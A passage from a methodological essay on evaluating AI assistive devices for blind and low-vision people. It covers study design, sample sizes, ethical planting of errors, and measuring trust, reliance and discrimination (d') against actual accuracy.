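Later reviews show little improvement. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of navigation aids, also reports a median of 12 participants per study. In the five studies whose numbers it confirmed, 21 of the 82 participants were blindfolded sighted people.

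Many papers include no blind participants. *Reporting Risks in AI-based Assistive Technology Research* (2024) found at least one visually impaired participant in only 16 of 85 papers. *What do Blind and Low-Vision People Really Want from Assistive Smart Devices?* (2025) reviewed 646 papers and found 105 with blind or low-vision participants, and only 38 that involved them in the design or in identifying needs. These shares are far lower than the 86% of evaluations in Brulé and colleagues' review, largely because that review covered only papers with a user evaluation, from leading human-computer interaction publications.

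Researchers disagree about how small a sample can be. *Quantifying the Cost of Manual Navigation* (2026), a study of reading on screens, considers five people with low vision acceptable. *AIDEN* (2025) tested an AI assistant with 28 visually impaired people and describes that number as too small for strong statistical conclusions. Both can be right, since five people may be enough to discover that a button is hard to find, while showing that a system prevents falls may take more than 28.

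One alternative is the single-subject design, which Brulé and colleagues suggest borrowing from special education and mobility training. Each person alternates several times between periods with and without the device, and the researcher looks for a change that appears every time the device is switched on. This design suits studies of guide dog users, for example, because a researcher may find only three or four, and an average across so few people would mean little.

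### Where and for how long

Noise, distractions and the rate of change are realistic in a participant's home or usual shop, but the researcher can know exactly what has changed only in a laboratory. In Brulé and colleagues' review, only 18.5% of the evaluations took place outside a laboratory, and only four lasted longer than four days.

Hong and Kacorri found a good compromise by delivering groceries, a phone and a laptop to participants' homes, along with camera glasses that let the researchers watch over a video call. A study of change notifications could use a similar setup, with a housemate moving a few agreed objects each day and logging each move.

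Longer studies are valuable because people change how they use a device over time. *Tom Pouce III, an Electronic White Cane for Blind People* tested people who had used the cane or its predecessors for at least two years. It estimates that beginners would need several months before using the cane took less mental effort. StateScribe's participants had two hours, including training and the interview.

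### What to compare it with

The fairest test compares a device with the cane, dog or remaining sight that the person would otherwise use. Such tests are rare. *Wearable Travel Aids for Blind and Partially Sighted People* found few that compared a device with the long cane, and those used few participants and routes.

Gogate, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of the Effectiveness of Smart Vision Glasses*, had 29 blind students walk an indoor and an outdoor route with a cane alone and with a cane plus talking glasses. Indoors, the glasses cut collisions from 4.3 to 2.0 per walk, but the walk took about 26 seconds longer.

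The students apparently walked the indoor route with the cane first, so some of the improvement could come from knowing the route. Half of them should have started with the glasses. Outdoors, the number of collisions fell from 1.6 to 0.6 with the glasses, but a second measure, whether the student hit an obstacle at all, got worse, rising from 0.1 to 0.6. It's hard to see how both results can be right.

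A stronger comparison has participants wear the device throughout but turns its warnings off some of the time. Mass Eye and Ear's *Wearable Devices Can Reduce Collision Risk in Blind and Visually Impaired People* (2021) describes a trial in which 31 people wore a chest camera at home for about a month. The device switched at random between an active mode, in which wristbands vibrated when the camera detected an imminent collision, and a silent mode, in which it recorded but gave no warning. Neither the wearers nor the researchers who counted collisions on the videos knew which mode was on. Collisions were 37% less frequent in the active mode.

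A study of a notifier could use the same method. The silent periods would show how many changes people find without notifications while carrying the same phone and walking the same routes.

### Tasks, including visits where nothing changes

According to the published plan, 168 of the 269 tasks in StateScribe's study concerned changes that happened during a visit. Only 101 concerned changes between visits, although comparing visits is the system's main purpose. The completion rates combine both kinds of task, so they could hide a weakness at comparing visits. A researcher should report a separate rate for each kind.

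Some visits should contain no changes, so that the study can measure how often people report changes that didn't happen, both with the system and without it. In Kolarik and colleagues' experiment, the board was absent on 6 of the 24 trials in each condition. When the blind participants were listening for echoes, they were excellent at detecting the board, but they also reported an obstacle on 27% of the empty trials.

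Participants must not be able to tell by sound which visits include a change. If they hear a chair scrape, they know something has moved. On visits without a change, the researcher can pick up an object and put it back where it was. Alternatively, the researcher can ask participants to wait outside during the setup for every visit.

### 269 tasks are not 269 people

The 269 results come from nine people, and how well each person aims the camera will tend to affect many of their results. The results are therefore not independent, and the 95% margin of error around 84% completion is probably wider than the about 4 percentage points that 269 independent results would give.

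Statisticians describe this similarity with the within-person correlation $\rho$. It is 0 if a person's result on one task says nothing about their result on another, and 1 if each person either completes everything or nothing. For $n$ people with $m$ tasks each, the equivalent number of independent results is:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

StateScribe's participants did about 30 tasks each. If $\rho$ is 0.1, then:

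$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{269}{1+28.9\times0.1}\approx69$$

| Assumed correlation | Equivalent independent results | 95% margin around 84% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 269 | 4 points |
| 0.1 | 69 | 9 points |
| 0.3 | 28 | 14 points |

The 0.1 is only an assumption, but it is a modest one. Anyone with the individual results could estimate the real value.

Giving each person more tasks would hardly help. As the number of tasks per person, $m$, grows, the equivalent number of independent results approaches $n/\rho$, where $n$ is the number of people and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same person. With nine people and a correlation of 0.1, that limit is 90, and doubling the number of people would double it.

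The courtyard figure of 89.6% is even less certain. It comes from four people, and its margin of error, assuming the same correlation, is about 12 points, so it doesn't show that the system works better outdoors.

The tasks also repeat the same 38 changes. Half the participants missed the shopping cart's removal, so three more changes like that one would have lowered the completion rate. A statistical model that accounts for differences among participants and among changes would give a more realistic margin of error.

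### Planting errors without hurting anyone

Researchers can wait for a system to make mistakes, as Hong and Kacorri did, or plant them. Natural errors are realistic, but one participant may encounter ten and another only two, and some may be dangerous. With planted errors, every participant can get the same number of false alarms and misses, and the researcher can choose harmless ones.

Planted errors raise an ethical problem because they deceive people about something they can't easily check, and blind participants may have joined the study hoping for a reliable aid. Telling participants in advance that the researchers have added some mistakes removes most of the deception. It also makes them more suspicious, so they will probably catch a larger share of errors than they would in everyday use.

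The collision trial used partial disclosure. According to Shaw, in *Electronic Warning System for the Visually Impaired*, participants knew that the device was a prototype and might not warn them in some situations, but they did not know that it had scheduled silent periods. They kept their cane or dog throughout. Six people reported eight minor incidents, such as brushing against an object, and there were no serious ones.

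Deliberately withholding a warning is harmless, in the sense of leaving participants no worse off than without the device, only if they haven't come to rely on the device, as they might after three weeks without an error. Random switching from the start makes such reliance less likely because participants never experience a long run of perfect warnings.

For a change notifier, the safest rule is to plant only errors that would still be harmless if the participant believed them completely:

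| Planted error | Use it? | If the participant believes it |
|---|---|---|
| "A cup has appeared on the table" (false) | Yes | They reach for nothing |
| Silence about a new price in a mock shop | Yes | They name the old price |
| "Barrier ahead" in an empty corridor (false) | Yes, with a researcher nearby | They stop or turn back |
| Silence about a chair in the walking path | No, but a light foam block could replace the chair | They could fall |
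| "The barrier has gone" (false) | No | They could walk into it |
| Any false announcement near traffic | No | They could step into the road |

A study therefore can't directly measure how people respond to the most dangerous errors. Researchers can ask people what they would do, but people often describe themselves as more careful than they are.

### Safety, consent and pay

Someone should accompany participants wherever they could get hurt. A researcher walked with each StateScribe user in the courtyard without interfering. In the earlier study of ChatGPT's live video, Chang and colleagues had two researchers accompany each participant and step in when necessary. A companion can distort the results, however, because people may walk more boldly with a helper nearby, and the helper's sharp breath can reveal that an announcement was false. It is best for the companion to walk slightly behind,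 say nothing except an agreed stop word, and record every intervention as a system failure.

Consent has to come from the participant. The students in Gogate and colleagues' study were 10 to 20 years old, and a teacher and the principal consented for them. A blind 20-year-old can decide alone, and younger students should have a say alongside their parents.

Researchers also need to offer more than a printed consent form. *Assistive technology use in domestic activities by people who are blind* (2023) describes adapting the consent process to the visual impairments of its 16 legally blind participants. This could mean emailing the form days ahead in a format that screen readers can handle, going through it aloud and recording spoken consent. Rating questions also need each option in words, because "5 out of 7" is hard to interpret without seeing the scale.

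The equipment also has to be accessible. In the ChatGPT study, participants needed to mute the assistant before talking to the researchers, so the phone had a clip-on guide that helped them find the button by touch. In a notifier study, participants should also be able to choose the speech rate they normally use. Otherwise an announcement may seem slow or unclear because of its speech rate rather than its content.

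After the last session, the researcher should go through the planted errors and the system's own errors with the participant, say how accurate the real system is, and offer to delete the participant's data. Discussing errors and accuracy matters most if participants already use a similar product, because they might otherwise trust it too much or too little. It also helps to explain that the planted errors were designed to be hard to detect, so that nobody feels foolish for missing them.

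Hong and Kacorri paid participants $15 an hour. The ChatGPT study paid $50 for two hours, plus transport, and *What do Blind and Low-Vision People Really Want from Assistive Smart Devices?* paid 50 Australian dollars for an interview of about an hour. Travel can take longer than the session and should also be paid for. Participants should receive the full amount even if they stop early. They shouldn't get a bonus for catching errors, since that would make them check more than they normally do.

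### A better study, with numbers

Suppose 24 blind and low-vision people each come for four two-hour sessions, about a week apart. At least half have no more than light perception, and at least half are over 50. Each session takes place in a different mock flat or shop, which participants first explore until they know it.

They then make 12 visits of about three minutes each, in random order. They use only their usual aids on four visits and also have the notifier on the other eight. Half of the visits of each kind contain three changes, and the other half contain none. Each session therefore has 6 changes to find with the usual aids alone and 12 with the notifier.

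The announcements come from a script, because a live model would add errors of its own. In each session, the notifier has a different combination of error rates:

| Version | Real changes announced | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few errors | 10 | 2 | 2 | 83% | 83% |
| Many false alarms | 10 | 2 | 10 | 50% | 83% |
| Many misses | 6 | 6 | 2 | 75% | 50% |
| Many of both | 6 | 6 | 10 | 38% | 50% |

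Four versions can be arranged in 24 orders, so each participant gets a different order. The order matters because someone who starts with many false alarms may still be suspicious a week later. Using a different voice for each version would help participants treat them as separate systems.

After every visit, the researcher asks which objects have changed and notes what the participant checked by hand. If false alarms reduce only compliance, participants will check announcements more often in the versions with many false alarms, but won't search more when nothing is announced. If they do search more, false alarms have reduced reliance too, as they did for the sighted students with unreliable gauge alarms.

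Misses may have no effect if people never find out about them. To test this, the researcher could tell 12 of the 24 participants after each visit what had changed. If only those 12 become more careful when the system is silent, a developer can't expect ordinary users to adjust to a system that misses many changes.

For each version, the study would produce 288 results on real changes (12 from each of 24 people). With a within-person correlation of 0.1, these would give as much information as about 137 independent results, and the margin of error around 84% would be about 6 points. The margin for a difference between two versions would also be about 6 points, compared with 9 if a separate group of 24 people tested each version. The 6-point margin for the difference assumes that people who do well with one version do equally well with the others, so the real margin would be somewhat wider.

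At $25 an hour, pay for the 192 hours of sessions would come to $4,800, plus travel, which a company or a funded laboratory could afford. Finding 24 people who can come four times may be harder, but two laboratories in different cities could share the work.

The first stage would still include 30 changes an hour, far more than in everyday life. Its versions with many false alarms would produce 25 false alarms an hour, less than half the 56 estimated for StateScribe. A second stage should therefore take place at home over several weeks, with a real notifier that randomly switches its announcements about prices and household objects on and off. Any hazard warnings should stay on throughout.

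## Measuring usefulness, trust and reliance

Such a study has to assess separately whether the notifier helps people, whether they trust it, and whether it deserves that trust, because the answers can differ. A notifier that announces only what the user's cane would have found anyway may deserve high trust but provide no help. Another might halve a user's collisions even though the user believes far too many of its false price alerts.

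### Changes, collisions, time and help

The most direct measure of usefulness is how many more changes people notice in time to act with the notifier than without it. Suppose participants notice 40% of the changes in time with a cane and their hearing, and 75% when they also have the notifier. The notifier then adds 35 percentage points, even if its recall is 80%. The gain will probably be small for boxes on the pavement and large for prices, so testers should report it separately for each kind of change.

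Noticing changes should also have practical benefits, such as fewer collisions, less wasted time or fewer requests for help. NYU Langone Health tested UNav, a phone app that gives step-by-step directions, with 20 blind and low-vision people. The outcomes included travel time, wrong turns, stops and cane contacts. Cane contacts are hard to interpret because a cane works by touching things, so contacts with the body are a clearer sign of trouble.

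Requests for help are an ambiguous measure too, because someone who stops asking shop staff about prices may have become more independent or may be believing wrong prices. A tester should also check whether shoppers paid what they expected.

Collision counts need an adjustment for exposure, since someone who walks down busier streets has more things to bump into. Shaw reports that the home trial of the vibrating wristbands counted contacts per 100 true hazards per hour. The median was 13.8 with the warnings off and 9.3 with them on, a drop of 33%. Mass Eye and Ear gives 37%, probably because its figure comes from a statistical model and not from the two medians.

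This kind of measurement takes a lot of work. The trial produced 368 hours of walking video. In an editorial that Physician's Weekly summarises, Gerald McGwin and Cynthia Owsley point out that someone has to watch the footage, that judging behaviour on video is subjective, and that participants use devices inconsistently. If two people scored the same sample of clips, their disagreements would show how subjective the counts are.

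### The Mobilio trial

Mobilio, a navigation app from Harvard, provides a good example of a controlled comparison. The user wears a phone on the chest. The app uses the phone's camera to find walkable paths and steers the user with beeps from the left or right. It also measures how accurately each person follows the beeps and adjusts them for that person.

Raymond Liu and Patrick Slade tested it with nine blind and five visually impaired people. According to Harvard SEAS's *A Smartphone Navigation App for People with Blindness and Low Vision*, each participant walked an outdoor path and an indoor obstacle course with a cane and Google Maps, and again with a cane and Mobilio. Nature Asia's *AI smartphone app helps people with blindness navigate outdoors* (2026) gives these average results:

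| Task | Measure | With Mobilio, compared with Google Maps |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor path | Time | 13% shorter |
| Outdoor path | Spoken corrections needed | 72% fewer |
| Obstacle course | Contacts with surroundings | 41% fewer |
| Obstacle course | Time | 17% longer |

Every participant tried both systems, so differences in cane skill between people don't distort the comparison. The order in which they tried the systems still could, as in the trial of the talking glasses, and Harvard SEAS doesn't mention the order.

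Google Maps can't detect obstacles, so the indoor result is in effect a comparison with the cane alone. The 41% drop was in contacts per course. Since people also took 17% longer, contacts per minute fell by about 50% ($0.59/1.17\approx0.50$). A maker who reported the per-minute figure would make the app look better just because people walked more slowly.

Slower walking may explain some of the drop in contacts. A researcher could test this by having people walk the course at the slower pace with only a cane. Harvard SEAS reports the faster outdoor walk and the 41% figure but omits the main drawback, which is that people walked the obstacle course more slowly.

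This was a test of navigation rather than change notification, because Mobilio steers people around a chair whether it appeared today or has stood there for years. To test a notifier in a similar way, researchers could let participants learn the course until they rarely touch anything, then move some of the obstacles and compare how often participants touch the moved obstacles with notifications on and off.

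### Mental effort

A notifier can reduce collisions and still be too tiring to use. Researchers often measure effort with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on things like mental demand, time pressure and frustration. In *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026) showed 35 people, 12 of them visually impaired, videos of a ride in a self-driving car that gave different amounts of spoken information. To spare participants a long form, they used only one NASA-TLX question and two questions on trust.

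People may not notice how much attention a device takes, or may forget by the end of the session, so a second task can measure it more directly. On an indoor course, for example, a tester could play recorded car sounds and ask participants to tap the phone whenever they hear one. If they miss more cars while the notifier is speaking, its speech is masking the sound or taking their attention, either of which would be dangerous in a street.

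### What trust questionnaires ask

The most common trust questionnaire in AI research dates from 2000, when Jian, Bisantz and Drury designed it for automation in general. It has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the AI", and five express distrust.

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested a trust questionnaire with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One system worked well and the other failed. The failing chatbot gave wrong answers to simple questions, and the failing car apparently didn't slow down for a pedestrian. Trust scores differed clearly between the systems that worked well and those that failed.

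Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a single score. The two scores were strongly negatively correlated (−0.70), but some people can still be fairly high on both. For example, a user might be confident about a notifier's prices but wary of its directions. Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both.

However, the failures in this test were obvious, such as the bad chatbot's claim that the sky is brown. A blind shopper who hears a wrong price may have no reason to doubt it, so a faulty notifier could still get a high trust score on the same questionnaire.

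The test also doesn't show whether the questionnaire works as well for blind people who hear the statements instead of reading them. A listener has to remember a seven-point scale while answering 12 statements, and a high number means trust on some statements and distrust on others. Before using the questionnaire, a researcher should try it aloud with a few blind people and ask them to explain their answers.

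Shorter versions are easier to listen to. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), a review of such scales, describes one with two questions, whether people trust the system and whether they are prepared to rely on it, plus space for comments. But a single overall rating can hide important differences. Participants in *Say It My Way* generally trusted Be My AI less about where things were than about other matters. A researcher should therefore ask separately whether people believe an object has changed and whether they believe its reported location.

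### Why a high rating isn't enough

Trust ratings can rise without any improvement in the system. Colley and colleagues compared three versions of a self-driving car. The first gave only safety signals, the second also explained its manoeuvres and route updates, and the third added information about sights and the destination. Participants trusted the car more when it gave more than safety signals, although it drove no better. The gain seemed to level off at the second version, which visually impaired participants often preferred.

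Explanations may be a good reason to trust a car more, because they let passengers follow what it is doing. But a notifier that describes every change in more detail could gain trust in the same way while making just as many errors. StateScribe's average trust rating of 5.7 can't show whether its users trusted it too much.

A more useful question is "Of the last ten announcements, how many do you think were right?" The researcher can compare the answer with the notifier's actual precision. If people say nine and only seven were right, they trust it too much. The researcher can also ask how many of the last ten real changes the notifier announced, and compare the answer with its recall. Most users will have little basis for answering this, so a confident answer would be a warning sign.

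### Telling true announcements from false ones

The best evidence of deserved trust is how people respond to both true and false announcements. If participants accept 90% of the true announcements but also 70% of the false ones, they are accepting most announcements whether or not they are true, so the 90% alone is not good evidence that their trust is deserved.

Psychologists measure how well a listener can tell true announcements from false ones with a number called sensitivity, or $d'$ ("d prime"). In this model, each announcement seems more or less plausible to the listener, who accepts it if it seems plausible enough. True announcements seem more plausible on average, but some false ones seem more plausible than some true ones. If plausibility follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds, $d'$ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations.

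If $H$ is the share of true announcements that people accept and $F$ is the share of false ones that they accept, then:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. For the example:

$$d'=z(0.90)-z(0.70)\approx1.28-0.52=0.76$$

A $d'$ of 0 means that people accept true and false announcements equally often. Here are four imaginary listeners:

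| Listener | True announcements accepted | False announcements accepted | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 90% | 70% | 0.76 |
| Sceptical | 65% | 35% | 0.77 |
| Discerning | 90% | 30% | 1.81 |
| Indiscriminate | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The trusting and sceptical listeners are almost equally good at telling true announcements from false ones, but the sceptical listener needs more evidence before accepting an announcement and so rejects many more true ones. A general warning such as "This app can make mistakes" may only turn trusting listeners into sceptical ones. To help listeners tell true announcements from false ones, the announcements have to contain something that differs between the two, such as the earlier reading of a sign or a hedge that appears more often when the announcement is wrong.

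A low $d'$ also means that the user's judgement adds little protection. If $P$ is the notifier's precision, the share of accepted announcements that are true is:

$$\frac{PH}{PH+(1-P)F}$$

StateScribe's precision on its participants' recordings was 74%. Of the announcements the trusting listener accepted, 79% would be true, only slightly more than if the person believed everything. For the discerning listener, the share would be 90%.

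Hong and Kacorri's grocery experiment gives a rough idea of how well people can tell right names from wrong ones. Its average counts imply that participants accepted about 96% of right names and 54% of wrong ones, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.7. Users of a change notifier would probably do worse when they can't check a change by touch.

### How many announcements, and what counts as accepting one

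Measuring $d'$ well takes many announcements. In the proposed study with 24 participants, each person would hear 10 true and 10 false announcements from the version with many false alarms. For one person with a $d'$ of 0.76, the 95% margin of error would be about ±1.3, so researchers could not tell whether that person could spot errors at all. For the whole group, the margin would be about ±0.3, or somewhat wider because responses from the same person tend to be similar.

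With so few announcements, some people will accept all the false ones, which gives a rate of 1, and $z(1)$ is infinite. A common solution is to add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the number of announcements, which turns 10 out of 10 into 10.5 out of 11.

The researcher also has to decide in advance what counts as accepting an announcement. Someone told about a new price could accept it by putting the product back on the shelf or by stating the price as a fact. Someone who hears about a box and feels for it with the cane is checking the announcement. It is best to record the first reaction and the final judgement separately, because someone who checks every announcement and is always right in the end has an excellent final $d'$ but may put in more effort than the notifier saves.

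People can act on a false announcement without trusting it too much. If a barrier might be ahead, a sensible person stops even if they think the warning is probably wrong. Stopping at 70% of false barrier warnings could therefore be good judgement, even though believing that share of false price alerts is a mistake. To measure trust in warnings, a researcher can ask people after each stop how likely they thought a real barrier was.

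Comparing versions with different error rates also tests whether trust is calibrated. If people accept 90% of announcements at 83% precision and still accept 90% at 38%, their trust isn't calibrated, even if it looked reasonable in the first version.

### Checking during silence

Reliance on silence is harder to measure because nothing observable happens when someone decides not to check. Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues (2024) give a rare example in *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications*. A woman with low vision wanted to enter a chapel alone, so she photographed it. The description mentioned no people, so she concluded the chapel was empty.

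The photo shows only pews, so she was right that nobody was there. But the app made many errors, and its failure to mention people is weak evidence that there are none. If the researchers had recorded only whether her conclusion was correct, they would have missed how much she relied on that omission.

In a controlled study, researchers can count how often people check for changes while the notifier is silent. A check could be reaching towards an object's usual place, asking the notifier a question, or deliberately pointing the phone at something again. Ordinary cane sweeps shouldn't count, since cane users make them all the time.

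Researchers should compare how often people check objects themselves when using a notifier that misses few changes and one that misses many. Suppose people check 20% of unchanged objects with the first and 21% with the second, although the second misses half of all changes. They then don't realize how unreliable its silence is as a sign that nothing has changed. Researchers should also report how many missed changes people found anyway, since those misses did little harm.

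### Two weeks with a description app

In two studies by overlapping research teams, blind and low-vision people used a photo description app for two weeks and rated it after each use. Neither app announced changes, but in both studies the researchers saved the photos and judged the accuracy of the descriptions, so they could compare it with participants' trust.

In the earlier study, by Gonzalez and colleagues, 16 participants used an app built on Microsoft's image description service. The later study, *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, had 20 participants, who in late 2024 used VisionPal, an app that ran on GPT-4o and could also answer follow-up questions about a photo.

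| | Earlier study (2024) | VisionPal (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Diary entries analysed | 316 | 551 |
| Good descriptions | 32% mostly matched what a sighted person would see | 92% contained no false details |
| Fully correct follow-up answers | Not offered | 57% |
| Average satisfaction | 2.76 out of 5 | 4.13 out of 5 |
| Average trust | 2.43 out of 4 | 3.76 out of 5 |

In the earlier study, people on average trusted accurate descriptions more and were more satisfied with them, but individual ratings didn't consistently follow accuracy. One woman photographed a church pew and got the description "a wood cabinet with a white device". Knowing where she was helped her work out that the device was a piece of paper with sermon notes. She rated her trust 3 out of 4 and her satisfaction 4 out of 5, which reflected what she had deduced. Users might also rate a change notifier highly after a garbled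 announcement if they can work out what it meant.

Participants learned what the app could do by trying it on things they already knew, in places such as their homes and nearby shops, which the researchers call "practice grounds". About 12% of the photos were such tests. Someone using a change notifier could test it similarly by asking a housemate to either move a chair or leave it in place, without saying which. A few of these tests would teach them something about the changes the notifier misses that they wouldn't learn from ordinary use.

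Trust and accuracy were both higher with VisionPal than in the earlier study. On a four-point scale, VisionPal's trust score would be 3.07, compared with 2.43 in the earlier study. The comparison is rough because the participants and the wording of the options differed. At least some of the extra trust was deserved, since the descriptions had improved so much.

The follow-up answers were much less reliable. Participants asked 549 questions that could be answered from the photos. VisionPal answered 311 fully correctly and gave some false information in 122 answers (22%). In the other cases, it gave a correct but incomplete answer, declined, ignored the question or failed to respond. It did worst on questions about text and graphics, giving false information in 35% of the answers. Some errors were subtle, such as a medicine dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg. GPT-4o is now an old model, so current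 apps probably give false information less often.

Yet participants gave one of the two lowest trust ratings in only 26 of 446 completed entries (6%). This can't be compared directly with the 22%, because a single rating covered the first description and any answers that followed. Low ratings typically came when people could immediately check what VisionPal told them. One man asked whether some cheese had blue mould, and VisionPal told him none was visible. He found out there was mould only because a friend was there to look.

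### What a diary catches and what it misses

A diary study can show how trust changes as people get used to a system. One VisionPal user gradually stopped cross-checking its answers after it had been right many times. A two-hour session might have shown only her early caution. Skipping these checks may have been reasonable for descriptions but risky for text.

Diaries also capture situations that a researcher wouldn't think to stage. One participant used VisionPal to check on her guide dog while she ran on a treadmill, and another got the wrong seat number while boarding a plane. About a third of the entries came from outside people's homes. A notifier that works well in a mock shop may face unexpected situations like these in its first week of real use.

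Participants decided when to use the app and what to report, and each submitted between 5 and 62 VisionPal entries. Of the 551 entries, 105 had an incomplete survey. If people skip the survey when they are in a hurry or annoyed, the ratings will be too favourable. Daily reminders encouraged use, and participants knew that researchers would see their photos. The instructions also told them not to base critical decisions on the app alone, which may have made them more careful than usual.

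The biggest gap in measurement is errors that users don't notice. The VisionPal researchers found many of these only because they had the photos and checked every answer. A survey about problems would have revealed the mouldy cheese, but not a wrong dose that the participant believed.

Missed changes are even harder to measure because there is no notification to rate, so a home study needs its own record of what changed. Researchers can have a housemate keep a log, and they can also compare the camera views in randomly chosen periods of the stored recordings. The recordings will show changes the notifier missed within the camera's view, but the log is needed for anything outside it.

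### What each claim requires

A maker's evidence often supports a narrower claim than the one in its advertising. This is the minimum that a buyer or reviewer should ask for:

| Claim | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| "It detects changes accurately" | Precision, recall and false alarms per hour on recordings by blind users, including visits where nothing changed |
| "It helps people notice changes" | More changes found in time with the notifier than with people's usual aids alone |
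| "It prevents collisions" | Fewer body contacts with its warnings on than off, in random order, with walking times also reported |
| "It is easy to use while walking" | Effort ratings and a test of whether people still hear traffic sounds |
| "People trust it" | Separate trust and distrust ratings from blind users after weeks of use |
| "People are right to trust it" | How often they accept true and false announcements, and how often they check during silence, at several error rates |
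| "It works in everyday life" | Weeks of use at home, with an independent record of what changed |
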